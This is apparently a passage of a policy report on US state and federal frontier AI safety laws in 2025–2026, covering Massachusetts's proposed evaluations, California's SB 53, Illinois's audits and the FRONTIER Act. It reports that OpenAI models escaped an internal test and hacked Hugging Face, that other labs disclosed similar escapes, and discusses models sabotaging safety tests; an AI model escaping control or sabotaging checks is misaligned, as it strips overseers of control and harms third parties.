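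| | S. 37, January 2025 | S. 2630, October 2025 | Senate's bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed | SB 53 | SB 53, with additions |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Outside check | Yearly investigation | None | Yearly audit, and an evaluation every 120 days |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |

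### An evaluation every 120 days

The outside checks came from Amendment 471, which the Senate adopted during its debate, according to Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). Senator Michael Rush offered the amendment, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) contains its text. Large developers would have to:

- publish a report on the catastrophic risks of their models, with the evidence and reasoning behind it, and update it at least every 180 days
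- hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their safety framework and the disclosure rules
- hire evaluators at least every 120 days to make their own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk

The audit clause closely follows the one in the Illinois law that Pritzker had signed 17 days before, including its requirement that auditors have "demonstrated competence". According to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), the evaluation would be the first of its kind in a state law.

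If a developer changed its framework to make outside tests for biological weapons optional and then skipped them, an Illinois auditor would find that it had complied, but a Massachusetts evaluator would still have to assess the biological risk. The evaluator would also assess how far the developer's models could automate AI research, and whether that made their risks harder to control. It would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and would state in a public report whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions.

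Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. The amendment also doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so they could launch one between evaluations. But the evaluators' access isn't limited to models already on sale, so they might test a powerful model before the public could use it.

Evaluators would be more independent than auditors are in Illinois, though developers would probably still pay them. The amendment bars evaluators from depending financially on the developer and requires them to disclose to the attorney general their funding and any recent work for the developer. The attorney general would also have to arrange public or pooled funding, but only if the legislature provides money.

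The schedule is a weakness because developers might have to hire evaluators before the state had decided who was qualified. Audits and evaluations would begin on January 1, 2027, for companies that had already qualified as large developers for 180 days, but the attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to write standards for evaluators. This timing makes the trade groups' complaint about Illinois's audits more persuasive here than in Illinois, which gave companies and auditors until 2028.

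### Anthropic's split from OpenAI and Google

Anthropic called the Senate's proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" and has argued that states should adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard. Cesar Fernandez, speaking for the company, said the bill would raise safety standards while letting innovation continue. Two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, also supported it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

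OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to adopt yearly audits like those in Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who leads its state policy work, compared those audits to a car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He said inconsistency in the rules doesn't make anyone safer and "just means confusion". OpenAI also warned that the Massachusetts evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the same risks that worried lawmakers.

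The warning about delay is weaker than the one about cost. The amendment doesn't require developers to hold back a model, although a developer might choose to wait if it expected a critical public report. Three or more evaluations a year would take staff time away from releases. The comparison with a car inspection also supports the other side, because an inspection of the lights would not reveal a dangerous engine.

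The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported in September that Anthropic also disagreed with Google. PYMNTS's summary of that report gives OpenAI's reasons but not Google's.

Anthropic's support doesn't make this a company-drafted bill. In October, Finegold spoke at an Axios event where the backdrop carried Anthropic's logo. Moberg (2026), in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*, reports that Finegold argued there that AI should be a federal priority but that states should step in. The event shows that the company and the sponsor were on good terms, but not who wrote the amendment.

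### A frontier law inside an economic development bill

The Massachusetts proposal had not become law by December 3, 2026, when the House and Senate were still negotiating. The House had passed its own version of the economic development bill 148–2 on July 8, with no frontier rules. Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* proposed a text much like California's, but the House version did not include it. The two chambers appointed negotiators on July 30, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The bill will die unless both chambers pass a final version by January 5, 2027, four days after the evaluations were supposed to begin. Governor Maura Healey, who left AI safeguards out of her original proposal, would also have to agree.

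The result will be hard to interpret because the same bill funds housing, regulates electric scooters and bans cryptocurrency kiosks. If negotiations collapse over housing, the evaluation requirement will fail without legislators having rejected it. If the bill passes, some legislators will have voted for it despite the frontier rules. A final bill that kept California's text and dropped only the evaluation requirement would be the clearest evidence of a limit.

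### OpenAI asks California for a stronger law

In late July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. On August 21, a day after Ryan's report on Massachusetts, OpenAI published its request to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes three changes:

- the act would apply to frontier models during training and evaluation
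- developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information
- developers would need stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop it from getting around their internal controls

The definition of a serious incident matters most, because the hack had fallen outside SB 53's definition. OpenAI's definition would cover a hack that hurt nobody, but it is narrow and closely fits what had just happened to OpenAI. It would not cover a model that secretly sabotaged its developer's safety tests, because no other organization would lose confidential information.

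In September OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, according to Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, an article on a site that appears to publish machine-written news. That makes it weaker evidence than a statement from the company. The bills were:

| Bill | Subject |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Independent assessments of AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Standards for AI auditors |
| SB 1119 | Child safety and parental controls |
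| AB 1864 | Safeguards against biological threats involving AI |

As of September 10, all four bills were waiting for Newsom's decision. The legislature had already settled their text, so OpenAI's endorsement could have influenced only the governor. The gap in SB 53 apparently remained in November, when Ziosi and colleagues were still asking for fuller incident reporting.

If Nair is right, OpenAI backed independent risk assessments in California weeks after opposing them in Massachusetts. The two positions could be consistent if the company objected mainly to the frequency and depth of the evaluations Massachusetts wanted. They are less consistent with a general objection to outsiders judging a model's risks.

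PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026), published on December 8, reports that California lawmakers also want independent auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The state's new legislature had convened the day before. The word "bill" in the headline doesn't establish that a legislator had introduced one, and the strength of the proposal is hard to judge from the idea alone. An auditor working in a developer's building could notice a skipped test within days, while a yearly audit might take months to find it. But the auditor might come to depend on the company's goodwill, unless someone else paid the auditor and the law guaranteed access to staff and records.

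### Bills in other states

Several other states considered additions to the shared text in 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan explain that Nebraska's LB 1083, Tennessee's HB 1898 and Utah's HB 286 would have required plans to protect children. Michigan's HB 4668 was closer to New York's original RAISE Act and added an outside auditor to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols.

None of the four states had joined California, New York and Illinois by July, when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described those three states' laws as a common template. Michigan's bill was still pending in June. The firm did not include Connecticut's SB 5 as a fourth version, although Lamont had signed it in May and it covers many uses of AI.

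Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists stricter bills that failed. An Illinois bill would have required a new risk assessment every 90 days. New York bills would have licensed advanced AI systems and made developers strictly liable for certain injuries, so victims would not have had to prove carelessness. Virginia took a smaller step by enacting a measure on independent verification organizations, which it assigned to its legislature's technology commission. Most bills fail in any year, so these failures are only weak evidence that the shared text now limits what states will enact.

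### Learning, incidents and company positions

Lawmakers might propose stricter rules because they have learned from earlier laws, an incident has alarmed them, or companies have changed their positions. The dates rule out some versions of each explanation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Edly-Allen proposes yearly audits in Illinois |
| July 6 | Illinois enacts them |
| July 16 | Massachusetts committee backs a wider definition of an incident |
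| July 23 | Massachusetts Senate passes its bill with Amendment 471 |
| Late July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face's systems |
| August 21 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| November 18 | California officials publish recommendations for independent testing |

Massachusetts legislators could learn from Illinois that an audit requirement can pass, and they evidently borrowed its wording, but they can't have learned from the audits' results because the audits don't begin until 2028. SB 53 had been in force for about six months, long enough for critics to study its definitions. The wider definition of an incident could have come from that scrutiny, but it also resembles the one in HB 4705, so it may have been copied too.

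SB 53 was meant to help states learn by making companies disclose evidence about risks, but the incidents that led California's officials to reconsider the law came to light largely outside its disclosure requirements. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face hack without being legally required to, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later.

The hack can't explain the Massachusetts committee's definition, which came first, and it probably doesn't explain Amendment 471 either. The Senate's vote and the hack may have been only days apart, and someone had to draft several pages of rules before the vote. Earlier incidents could still have influenced the senators, and the hack may affect whether the negotiators keep the evaluations.

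The evidence that incidents mattered is better in California. OpenAI proposed a definition that covers the hack when it made its request about a month later. The governor's office cited dozens of incidents when it published the November recommendations. California's DMV similarly gave itself new powers over driverless cars after the failures at Cruise. But Arizona changed little after the death in Tempe, so a serious incident doesn't always lead to stricter law. California's DMV also had the authority to change its own rules, whereas closing the gap in SB 53 probably requires new legislation.

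Changes in company positions explain little of what the Massachusetts Senate did. Anthropic had already supported bills in Illinois that were stricter than the shared text, and OpenAI opposed the evaluations. In California, OpenAI did change its position, but possibly because of the hack. The order of events doesn't show how much the hack influenced legislators directly and how much it influenced them through OpenAI's lobbying.

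In 2026, different parts of the industry called for uniform state rules but cited different texts as the standard. In the spring, a coalition of smaller companies attacked Illinois's audit requirement because it departed from the framework in California and New York. In August, OpenAI, which had endorsed the Illinois bill, cited the same requirement as the standard Massachusetts should match. Appeals to consistency can slow the next state, but a requirement that one state adds to its law can also raise the standard that companies cite elsewhere.

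## Federal law and the power to freeze or raise state rules

Congress could settle which text is the standard by passing its own law. A federal law can be a floor, which lets states go further, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Suppose Congress enacted the text of California's SB 53, which requires no audits. If the law were a floor, Illinois could still require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. If it were a ceiling on frontier safety rules, leaving audits out would be enough to end the Illinois requirement, even if nobody in Congress had argued against audits.

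A federal ceiling can raise requirements in some states when it takes effect, then stop every state from raising them further. If Congress required yearly audits and barred states from adding to them, developers would face new duties in every state without an audit law, but Illinois could no longer make its own audits stricter.

The Center for American Progress (2025) explains that a moratorium pauses state authority without putting a federal standard in its place. The center prefers the approach of the Clean Air Act, which sets baseline federal standards and lets states adopt stronger ones. For new cars, however, the only stricter standard other states can adopt is California's. An AI law modeled on the car rule would leave companies with at most two sets of rules and still let one state experiment.

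### The moratorium and the executive order

Republicans first tried a moratorium in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) gives examples of enacted state laws that this language might void, drawn from five areas, including children's online safety and state agencies' own use of AI. Supporters offered to shorten the pause to five years, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum). Republicans were circulating preemption language again by November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Their attempt to attach it to the annual defense bill also failed.

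President Trump then acted without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds, including broadband grants, from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House released a framework for the federal law it wanted. Neither document could repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law.

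The clearest result in court came in Colorado, where the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit and the state replaced its act soon afterward. The order did not stop states from passing frontier AI laws. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later in the month the order was issued, and Illinois went further the next summer.

By then the administration had begun to worry about the models themselves. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary program to test frontier models' cyber abilities before release. On June 12 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and that this was the best reason for Congress to legislate.

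### Two subjects on which Congress never finished

Congress has tried before to replace state technology laws with one national rule. In 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. It would have overridden most state privacy laws and given individuals a limited right to sue. Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it didn't guarantee the protections her state's residents already had, and the full House never voted on it. Senator Maria Cantwell thought its enforcement was too weak. A successor bill stalled in 2024 over the same two issues.

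In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of driverless cars but let them keep control of licensing, insurance and traffic law. The Senate's version failed in 2018 after several Democrats objected to gaps in its safety rules and to clauses that could have kept injured passengers from suing in court. If the House bill had become law, carmakers could have argued that California's 2026 requirement for a safety case regulated performance and was therefore beyond the state's power.

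In both cases the states kept legislating. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when the 2022 bill failed, and 24 do now. Any new federal bill would therefore have more state laws to displace, and more legislators would have laws to defend.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal frontier law in June 2026. As Lehane summarizes it, the federal government would lead testing of the most advanced models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. Developers would face independent audits, incident reporting, strong security standards and whistleblower protections.

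All four duties have state precedents, though only Illinois requires audits. OpenAI's blueprint would therefore extend nationwide a duty that California and New York had dropped. OpenAI already has, or will soon have, each duty the blueprint borrows from the states in at least one large state.

Lehane names no state law that the blueprint would displace, and accepts that state laws "will not all be identical". But he wants "a single national frontier safety regime", and would have states serve as laboratories only on subjects outside frontier safety, such as electricity and the environment, AI education, and protecting young people. He would leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Under that division, the Massachusetts evaluations would clearly be lost. Illinois's audits would probably survive as a federal duty, but Illinois would no longer control them.

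### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft closely followed the three states' laws on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. The draft used California's longer reporting deadline and left out the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require.

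The draft's outside checks were stronger than Illinois's. Illinois's auditors check whether a company kept its promises. The draft's "independent verification organizations", private bodies that CAISI would license, would also judge every six months whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

In exchange, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. The sponsors and their critics disagreed about how much this covered. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) listed the three frontier laws, a California law on summaries of training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated images. Bullock thought courts would read the phrase much more broadly, since a law that a company can obey only by changing how it trains a model regulates development, whatever its title. He cited a 2012 case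 in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. On that reasoning, the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions and parts of a Texas law against AI-generated child abuse material, and perhaps several states' chatbot rules for children.

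A safety group also criticized the draft, telling Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier parts of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23. It replaces the broad phrase about development with three subjects on which states could impose no "new substantive obligations": disclosure about catastrophic risks, third-party audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan states that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

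| | Illinois's SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that need outside checks | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, defined much as in the states | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Compliance audit | Yearly | Every six months | Yearly |
| Judgment on whether safeguards are adequate | None | Every six months | Ongoing, for the very largest companies |
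| Federal license for those judging adequacy | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Officials can suspend a model | No | No | Yes, in an emergency |
| State rules displaced | None | Laws specifically regulating model development | The three listed subjects |
| End of preemption | Not applicable | After three years | None |

The federal bill text from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) also borrows from California. It keeps the state's thresholds for catastrophic risk, and one of its examples is a model committing "theft, including such theft by false pretense", a phrase New York and Illinois had also copied. But the sponsors fixed the definition of a critical safety incident that had failed in California. Their version covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt, so a hack like the one on Hugging Face would probably have to be reported to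 federal officials.

The bill is stronger than any of the state laws in other ways. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. Any state's attorney general could opt in to enforce the disclosure and audit rules, so Ohio's attorney general, who can't enforce SB 53, could sue under the federal act.

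The federal act's ceiling on state rules protects every company that builds a model, but its audit duty covers only some of them. Illinois would require a developer to hire an auditor if it earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI in three years, enough to train a model above 10²⁶ operations. The federal act would not require an audit, because the developer has spent less than $1 billion, and it would also stop Illinois from requiring one. A younger company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would be audited under the federal act but not under Illinois's. The official in charge could later raise the thresholds by rule, according to Trahan's summary, which mentions no power to lower them.

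The list of three subjects (disclosure, audits and incident reporting) also omits state bans on releasing a model with an unreasonable catastrophic risk, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025. As worded, the clause seems to let a state forbid a dangerous release but not require an outside audit to find out whether a release is dangerous. A developer would surely argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, and a court might agree.

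The word "new" is also unclear. It could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, which is plainly what the sponsors intend, or only duties that states adopt after the act passes, which would leave all three existing laws in force.

*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), raised a more immediate problem. The ceiling would apply as soon as the bill became law, but a market of licensed verifiers would take years to develop. In the meantime, states could not enforce their rules, and the most demanding federal rules would have little practical effect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their replacements were ready. That change would add little to companies' existing duties, so it should be among the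 easier ones to win.

Under a less noticed clause, victims of a catastrophe that follows an assessment could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Families in the pathogen example could still sue a careless developer under ordinary state law, but not a careless verifier. Bullock had warned that almost nothing except the fear of lawsuits would stop Illinois's auditors from competing to be lenient. The federal bill would remove most of that fear and rely on licensing instead.

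### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals has become law. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

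Senators have been negotiating a separate draft. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care was central to SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, so part of that bill has returned in Congress, this time combined with preemption.

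Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will die and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to News From The States' *Democrats, industry groups press for immigration changes post-midterms* (2026), but Trump keeps his veto. Republicans who want preemption will probably have to offer more for it than they did in 2025.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

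Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei's plan, like OpenAI's, includes outside checks, but it goes further by letting officials intervene before a model exists. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also apply to training, but only when a catastrophe is imminent. The waiting period has no counterpart in the House bills or the three state laws. Amodei does not want a general pause.

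David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it regulates, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can afford resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and a company that helps design the tests may design ones that it passes.

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, had answered a similar objection in July. He said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) that basing coverage on very large development spending keeps the rules away from startups. That answers the complaint about small companies but not the one about who sets the standard. The waiting period in Amodei's plan counts against Sacks's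 theory, because it would fall hardest on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The plan's resident evaluators and outside tests fit the theory better.

Capture also poorly describes what most companies have asked the federal government for. A company that wanted the weakest possible rules would have preferred the 2025 moratorium, which displaced state laws and required nothing in return.

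### What the state laws changed

In 2025 Congress considered a proposal to remove state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place, and only one senator voted to keep it. Over the next year, states passed three frontier AI laws, and by the end of that year the same sort of preemption came with published safety frameworks, audits and federal enforcement.

Those laws plausibly changed the bargaining in two ways. They gave supporters of regulation something to lose, and so a reason to demand something in return for preemption. They also supplied text that the largest companies already had to obey or soon would. The evidence of copying is very strong, because Bullock found that the draft had taken some of its transparency rules "almost verbatim" from SB 53, and the office of the sponsor, Trahan, described the draft in its own answers as federalizing the three state laws.

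The evidence that state laws caused the bargain is weaker, because the models were changing too. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to support a bill. Obernolte had been looking for a Democratic partner for months before that.

OpenAI called the June draft a productive step forward, which shows that it supported the draft but not that it wrote it. Companies influenced the federal bills mostly indirectly, through the voluntary safety frameworks that the state laws had made compulsory.

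Outside critics also changed the bill's text. Bullock judged that the June draft would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause. After the sponsors narrowed the clause, he called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The quote appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, though several of the people quoted there still asked for changes.

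### One rule or many

Cost is the usual argument for a single national rule. Lehane warns that a patchwork of state laws would divert developers' money and staff from safety work, especially at small companies. This argument is less persuasive for frontier laws than it was for privacy laws, because the three states' texts are nearly the same and their main duties don't apply to small companies. It would be stronger if Massachusetts required evaluations every 120 days and another state required them on a different schedule.

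Expertise is a better argument for federal rules. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, up from its current $15 million, and let it pay technical experts above normal federal salaries. Bullock points out that xAI can comply with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, because the law lists topics to cover but sets no minimum quality. A federal agency could set that minimum, and it could use classified information about weapons, which no state can.

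Developers sell the same model everywhere, so a state that blocked a release could keep the model from people in other states who had no vote in the matter. This is a good reason to give one national authority the power to issue emergency orders, but a much weaker reason to stop a state from requiring a published report, which does no harm to readers in other states.

All three arguments support a federal law, but only those about cost and interstate effects support a limit on how strict state rules can be. Congress could fund CAISI, license auditors and set minimum standards while letting states go further.

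The first argument for leaving states free to regulate is that they can experiment. Both OpenAI's blueprint and the House bills include audits, which Illinois was the first to require. But Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so a federal ceiling on state rules in 2027 would end the experiment before it produced a result.

States can also correct mistakes sooner, as Massachusetts senators tried to do with SB 53's definition of a safety incident. If Congress writes the only definition, only Congress can correct it, unless it has given an agency that power. Bullock fears that the country would lock in a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" framework from 2026 while the models kept improving. SB 53 also already applies, whereas Congress has discussed a federal privacy law for years without passing it.

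### When early influence matters most

A company's influence over an early state law matters least under a federal floor, because if Congress copies a weak state law, other states can still add what it lacks. Under a moratorium, the wording hardly matters, because companies need only win the vote on whether states may act.

Company influence on a state law matters most if Congress copies that law as a permanent ceiling, because no state can then require the duties that companies kept out of it. If Congress had adopted SB 53 word for word as a ceiling in 2025, no state could have required audits in 2026 or widened the incident definition after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Similarly, if Congress had made Virginia's 2021 privacy act a ceiling, Maryland would still be held to the limit on data collection in Amazon's draft.

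An expiry date or a strong agency weakens this effect but does not remove it. The June draft's three-year limit would have forced a new negotiation, though companies would already have built their compliance programs around the federal text. The FRONTIER Act has no such limit, but it directs a Commerce official to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, which would reduce developers' freedom to choose their own promises. Developers would then have good reason to lobby that official, as Google once lobbied Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles.
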